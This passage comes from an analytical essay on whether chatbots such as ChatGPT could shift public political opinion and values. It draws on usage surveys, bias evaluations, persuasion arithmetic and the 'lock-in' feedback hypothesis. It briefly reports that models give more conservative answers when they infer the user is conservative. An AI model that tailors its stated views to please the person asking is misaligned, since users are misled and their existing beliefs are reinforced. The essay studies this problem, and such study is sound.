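ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier.

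ChatGPT's lead over its rivals depends on the measure. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* counts people who ever use each service. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* gives market share estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) counts website visits, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) counts website and app sessions together.

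| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |
| Market share, May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | EMARKETER |
| Visits to seven chatbot websites, October 2026 | 56.6% | 24.7% | 11.7% | Momentic |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% | EconoTimes |

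The figures above are shares of all chatbot use, most of which has nothing to do with news or politics. According to Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people across the countries surveyed use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette reports no growth in Britain or the United States. In Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), 4% of American adults often get news from a chatbot and 61% never do.

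These figures imply a small attention share. If the 10% who use chatbots for news give them a fifth of their news time, all chatbots together would have an attention share of 2%. By Prat's index, a single owner of all of them could then overturn a lead of about two points at most. Kennedy and Prat found at least one news organization with an attention share of 8% or more in every country they studied.

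But people also pick up political ideas when they are not looking for news. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found that 3.3–3.9% of conversations in two large collections of chatbot logs were political. ChatGPT had about 61 billion sessions in September 2026, or roughly 50 for each weekly user. If the same share of those sessions were political, the average user would have about two political sessions a month. This estimate is rough because a session is not the same as a conversation and some users surely have far more political sessions than others.

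The best evidence for a large attention share comes from search engines. Six in ten American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI summaries of search results, more than four times as many as use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute notes that Google withholds its summaries for some breaking news searches but shows them for questions about a story's background. The model behind Google's summaries may therefore have the widest political reach of any AI model, even though ChatGPT has more chatbot users.

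Attention may also be more concentrated where governments restrict the media. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* finds that politics takes up a larger share of conversations in authoritarian countries and in places with restricted internet access. People there have fewer independent sources to compare with a model's answers.

### Whether every user gets the same slant

A company can give the same model and standing instructions to all its users, which makes a consistent slant possible. Aldahoul and colleagues found that every model they tested fell on the Democratic side overall. Users also overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's description of research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors.

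OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT has much political slant. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the goal that ChatGPT have no political bias in any direction. The company tested its models with 500 prompts on 100 topics and looked for five kinds of bias, including presenting political opinions as the model's own and favoring one side of an ambiguous question. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says GPT-5 shows 30 percent less political bias than previous models*, the company found bias in fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses.

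That figure understates the rate among political responses, because most responses aren't about politics. If about 3.6% of them are, the rate among political responses could be as high as 0.3%. That is still far below the rate in Aldahoul and colleagues' study, where roughly one-fifth of ChatGPT's early answers to political questions leaned left or right. The gap may come partly from newer models and partly from different definitions, since an answer can favor one side's arguments without having any obvious fault. OpenAI also evaluated its own product.

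A stronger objection is that models adapt to the person asking. Models give more conservative answers when they infer that the user is conservative, and over half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A slant measured with English questions from an anonymous American may therefore not be the slant most people get. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that personalized answers may reinforce users' existing beliefs.

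Adaptation may not affect everything a model does. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT chose different news for users with different apparent politics and found no relationship. But it covered only 30 news articles, and the choice of stories varied greatly from day to day, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

A model's average effect shrinks quickly when it doesn't push all its users in the same direction. If it pushes 70% of them one way and 30% the other way with equal force, the net shift is only 40% of what a uniform slant would produce.

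### How far each person would move

Conversation may make a model more persuasive than a broadcast. In the British experiments, talking to a model moved opinion 41–52% more than reading a message it had written. If conversation increased the effect of a broadcaster's message by the same proportion, a persuasion rate of 10% would rise to about 14–15%. But researchers had told those models to persuade people, and models without such instructions had no detectable effect on Americans' policy views.

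People also use a chatbot more deliberately than they listen to the radio. Someone who turned on RTLM for music heard its politics anyway, whereas a chatbot user usually has to raise a political subject. The Reuters Institute reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions and 33% ask how reliable a source is. These habits should make them harder to mislead. But *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* finds that 89.5% of users' political messages seek information or help with writing and documents, and people who ask a question because they don't know the answer have little to compare the reply with. Deliberate use is therefore a good reason to expect smaller effects only when the subject is a familiar controversy rather than an obscure one.

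Trust probably makes chatbots more persuasive among current users. Reuters Institute finds that 20% of people trust news from AI chatbots, including 44% of those who use chatbots and 17% of those who don't. It also finds that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media. A persuasion rate measured among today's users would therefore overstate the effect on more skeptical people who start later, unless using a chatbot makes them trust it.

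The strongest reason to expect a lower persuasion rate is that users rarely discuss politics with the model. An average user's two political sessions a month would total 18 minutes if each lasted nine minutes, the average length of a conversation in the British experiments. Broockman and Kalla paid Fox News viewers to watch up to 30 hours of CNN in a month, about 100 times as long. Persuasion may not be proportional to time, but the persuasion rates for broadcasters came from audiences who heard far more political content.

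A persuasion rate of 10% therefore seems too high for ordinary use of a model that nobody has instructed to persuade. It is more plausible if the model's owner has deliberately slanted it on a question people often ask about. Both judgments are guesses, since nobody has measured a persuasion rate over months of normal use.

### The population calculation

The expected shift in a population's views is

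shift = share exposed × share not yet convinced × persuasion rate

Suppose 40% of people are exposed to a slanted model and 50% of them do not yet hold the view it favors. With a persuasion rate of 10%, support for the view would rise by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or two percentage points, from 50% to 52%. In a contest between two sides, the gap would change by four points.

| Case | Exposed | Not yet convinced | Persuasion rate | Shift (points) |
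|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low rate | 40% | 50% | 5% | 1.0 |
| Middle rate | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.0 |
| High rate | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Only Americans who use chatbots for news | 13% | 50% | 10% | 0.65 |
| Only Americans who often get news from chatbots | 4% | 50% | 10% | 0.2 |
| Americans who read AI search summaries | 60% | 50% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Very weak persuasion | 40% | 50% | 1% | 0.2 |
| A new question, with a high rate | 40% | 80% | 20% | 6.4 |

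The first input, 40% exposure, is easy to get wrong. It is close to the share of Americans who use ChatGPT, but many of them may never ask it about the subject in question. If exposure means getting news from a chatbot, the shift falls by about two-thirds and is similar to the effect of Fox News in 2000.

The calculation also assumes that users resemble everyone else. If 70% of a model's users already hold the view it favors, only 30% remain to be convinced, and the middle case falls from 2.0 points to 1.2. The shift is largest for the new question because more people are undecided and they should be easier to persuade, as German voters were in 1930.

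Suppose a rival model with the opposite slant reaches 25% of people and has the same persuasion rate of 10%. It can persuade only the 50% of people who hold the first model's view, so it shifts opinion by 1.25 points in the opposite direction. The net shift falls from 2.0 points to 0.75. With equal audiences, the two models' effects would cancel out on average.

A smaller rival can even have more influence if the larger model's view is already popular. Suppose 70% of the population already holds that view. The larger model can persuade only people in the remaining 30%, which adds 1.2 points of support, while its rival can persuade people in the 70%, which removes 1.75 points. Support for the popular view would fall by about half a point.

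### Rivals, friends and relatives

The effect of a rival depends on its slant as well as its size. If the smaller model leaned the same way as the larger one, the combined shift would be up to 3.25 points instead of 0.75. Since the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested all leaned in the same general direction, having several popular models protects against a slant less than you would expect from their market shares. Consumers are switching between AI assistants, according to EMARKETER, but switching corrects a slant only if the other assistant doesn't share it.

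News organizations are a more likely source of correction. According to Verasight, about three-quarters of American adults get news at least sometimes from news websites, and similar shares get it from search engines and social media. Nearly everyone who gets news from chatbots also gets it elsewhere. The people who consume the most news are also the most likely to use chatbots for it. NTV had less effect on Russians who used other sources of political news.

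Many people who use chatbots for news say they check the sources. In the 27 countries where the Reuters Institute asked, only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, but 4% of respondents, or almost half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People may exaggerate how often they do this, though, and readers of Google's AI summaries rarely click on the sources.

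There is little evidence about whether friends and relatives undo a model's influence. In broadcasting, personal contact sometimes spread the effect, as it seems to have done with RTLM, but the students in Chen and Yang's Beijing study passed on only a little of what they had read to their roommates. Someone who repeats a chatbot's answer at dinner could influence relatives who never use AI, or could be corrected by one who knows more about the subject.

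The broadcast estimates already include some correction from other sources. German voters in 1930 and Russian voters in 1999 had weeks to talk to their neighbors and read newspapers before they voted. Reducing a persuasion rate from those studies to allow for conversations with friends would therefore count the same correction twice. Most of the AI experiments, by contrast, measured opinion before participants had talked to anyone else about the subject.

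### Whether the shift lasts

In two sets of experiments, only about a third to two-fifths of the effect of a conversation with a persuasive model remained after a month. But people usually keep using a model after one conversation, and OpenAI reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they started. A slanted model could therefore keep renewing its effect, as a slanted broadcaster does while it stays on the air.

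Suppose the middle case repeats ten times, with the same 40% exposed and a tenth of those still unconvinced changing their minds each time. If nothing fades, support rises by 13 points. If half of the accumulated gain fades between rounds, support never gets more than about 3.6 points above where it started. The 13-point figure is probably too high even if nothing fades, because people who have resisted nine times should be harder to persuade than those who changed their minds the first time.

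The slant would also have to stay the same, but developers often change their models. OpenAI, for example, reports lower bias in GPT-5. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall and his coauthors found that a small change to the instructions made users see many models as more neutral. This makes an unwanted slant easier to correct, but a company could introduce one just as easily.

### From votes to values

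A shift in votes is weak evidence of a change in values, meaning what people consider important or right across many questions. Early access to Mediaset changed which party people supported without detectably changing their views on abortion or same-sex couples. Other behavior can also change without a change in values, as when some Rwandans joined in killing because they were afraid to refuse. Values can change without a matching change in politics, too. Western television seems to have strengthened East Germans' belief that effort matters without turning them against socialism.

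We therefore can't convert a change in votes into a change in values. Two points in the calculation above could mean that 2% of people adopted a new moral outlook, or that 2% changed their minds about one tax. The closest example of a lasting change in values in the broadcast studies is the belief in effort, which seems to have persisted for up to ten years after the whole country had the same television. Lasting that long doesn't show that the belief could no longer change.

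### When models learn from people they have influenced

AI's effects on values could last longer than broadcasting's because developers train models on what people write and on which answers people prefer. If a model changes its users' views, those views can enter the training data of the next model, which passes them on again. Radio stations also respond to their audiences, but they don't build their programs from millions of listeners' own words.

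Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that this feedback could lead to lock-in, where one set of ideas or values becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives shrink or disappear. They support this argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each makes a new measurement in every round, with some random error. People also consult the AI, which combines its own measurements with everyone's current beliefs. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains that person's earlier opinion. People therefore count their own views twice and become overconfident, and the AI then incorporates that overconfidence into its own estimate.

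Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Suppose everyone becomes one unit more confident without any new evidence. The AI takes in λ₁ from each of N − 1 people, so its confidence rises by (N − 1)λ₁. Each person then takes in λ₂ of that. After one trip around the loop, the original unit has become

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this is below 1, the echo dies away and the new measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while new measurements add to confidence only at a steady rate. Chance errors from the first few rounds then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people and one AI, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1.

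Even with a billion users, tiny weights may not be enough for lock-in, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI simply averages its users' confidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the expression reduces to λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to give the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence deserves, which would take far more trust than the example with 100 people implies.

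The wrong answer may also be close to the right one, because errors in the mathematical model are random and those of many people largely cancel out even in the first round. A shared slant would not cancel out, so feedback on an AI model that is already slanted would be more worrying. The equations also describe a question with a correct answer, and new measurements keep moving people toward it, but nothing equivalent does so for the question of how to weigh freedom against equality.

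### Simulated believers and real conversations

For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play people with opinions taken from a debating forum on Reddit. In each round, the simulated people consulted another copy of the model, presented as an expert authority, and revised their opinions. The authority's views came from the group. Over 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

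The simulation shows that the feedback can produce extreme agreement as well as compromise. But it is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. Real people also have jobs, children and neighbors that remind them why they disagreed.

The real conversations come from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on another website over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied those related to morality, politics or religion were. If feedback narrows people's ideas, variety should begin to fall faster when a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

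It did so at all three version changes on the main measure, though some other measures gave weaker or opposite results for one of the changes. The overall trends were less consistent. The variety of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, variety fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

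People's messages to a chatbot are a poor measure of their beliefs. If a new version were better at one task, users might bring it more requests of that kind, and the variety of concepts in their messages would fall without anyone changing their mind. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary. That evidence shows, at most, a change that feedback could explain.

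### What it would take to fix a population's values

Lock-in depends on how much of each shift in opinion feeds back through the next model. A broadcast-sized shift is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Suppose a model moves opinion by two points, and each later version adds a fraction r of the shift its predecessor caused. The total approaches 2 / (1 − r) points, which is four points if r is 0.5 and 20 if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until there is no one left to persuade.

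Nobody has measured r. The share of AI-generated text online gives some idea of how feedback might happen. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that about half of new online articles, blog posts and listicles are primarily AI-generated, a share that has been steady for over a year. But this text may not reflect anyone's beliefs, and developers can leave it out of the training data. Much of the political leaning in the models that Aldahoul and colleagues compared also came from later training, which developers control more directly.

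A developer that measures slant against a fixed standard and corrects it in every version would keep r low. User ratings are a less reliable standard. Hall suggests that companies measure how users perceive their models' slant and adjust the models accordingly. This makes sense if the models haven't influenced users' views. But if years of use had moved people's sense of the center, they would rate a slanted answer as neutral, and adjusting the model to match their ratings would preserve the slant.

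Strong feedback alone would still not be enough to lock in the values of a whole population. The main models would also have to share a slant, or their influences would partly cancel out. Families, schools and other media would have to fail to pass on different values to children. Personalized models would make people less likely to converge on the same values, although Qiu and colleagues warn that personalization may only replace one large echo chamber with a separate one for each user.

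Above all, the new values would have to survive a change of source. Several broadcast effects did not, including the effects of West German advertising on East German shoppers and of CNN on Fox News viewers. Values that last only as long as everyone uses the same model are not fixed, though that dependence would still be serious.

AI companies could test for feedback directly by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model and tracking what they write and believe for long enough to see whether the differences appear in later training data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for volunteers. Researchers could then measure how much slanted answers change the volunteers and how long the change lasts, but only a company could trace the effect into its next model.
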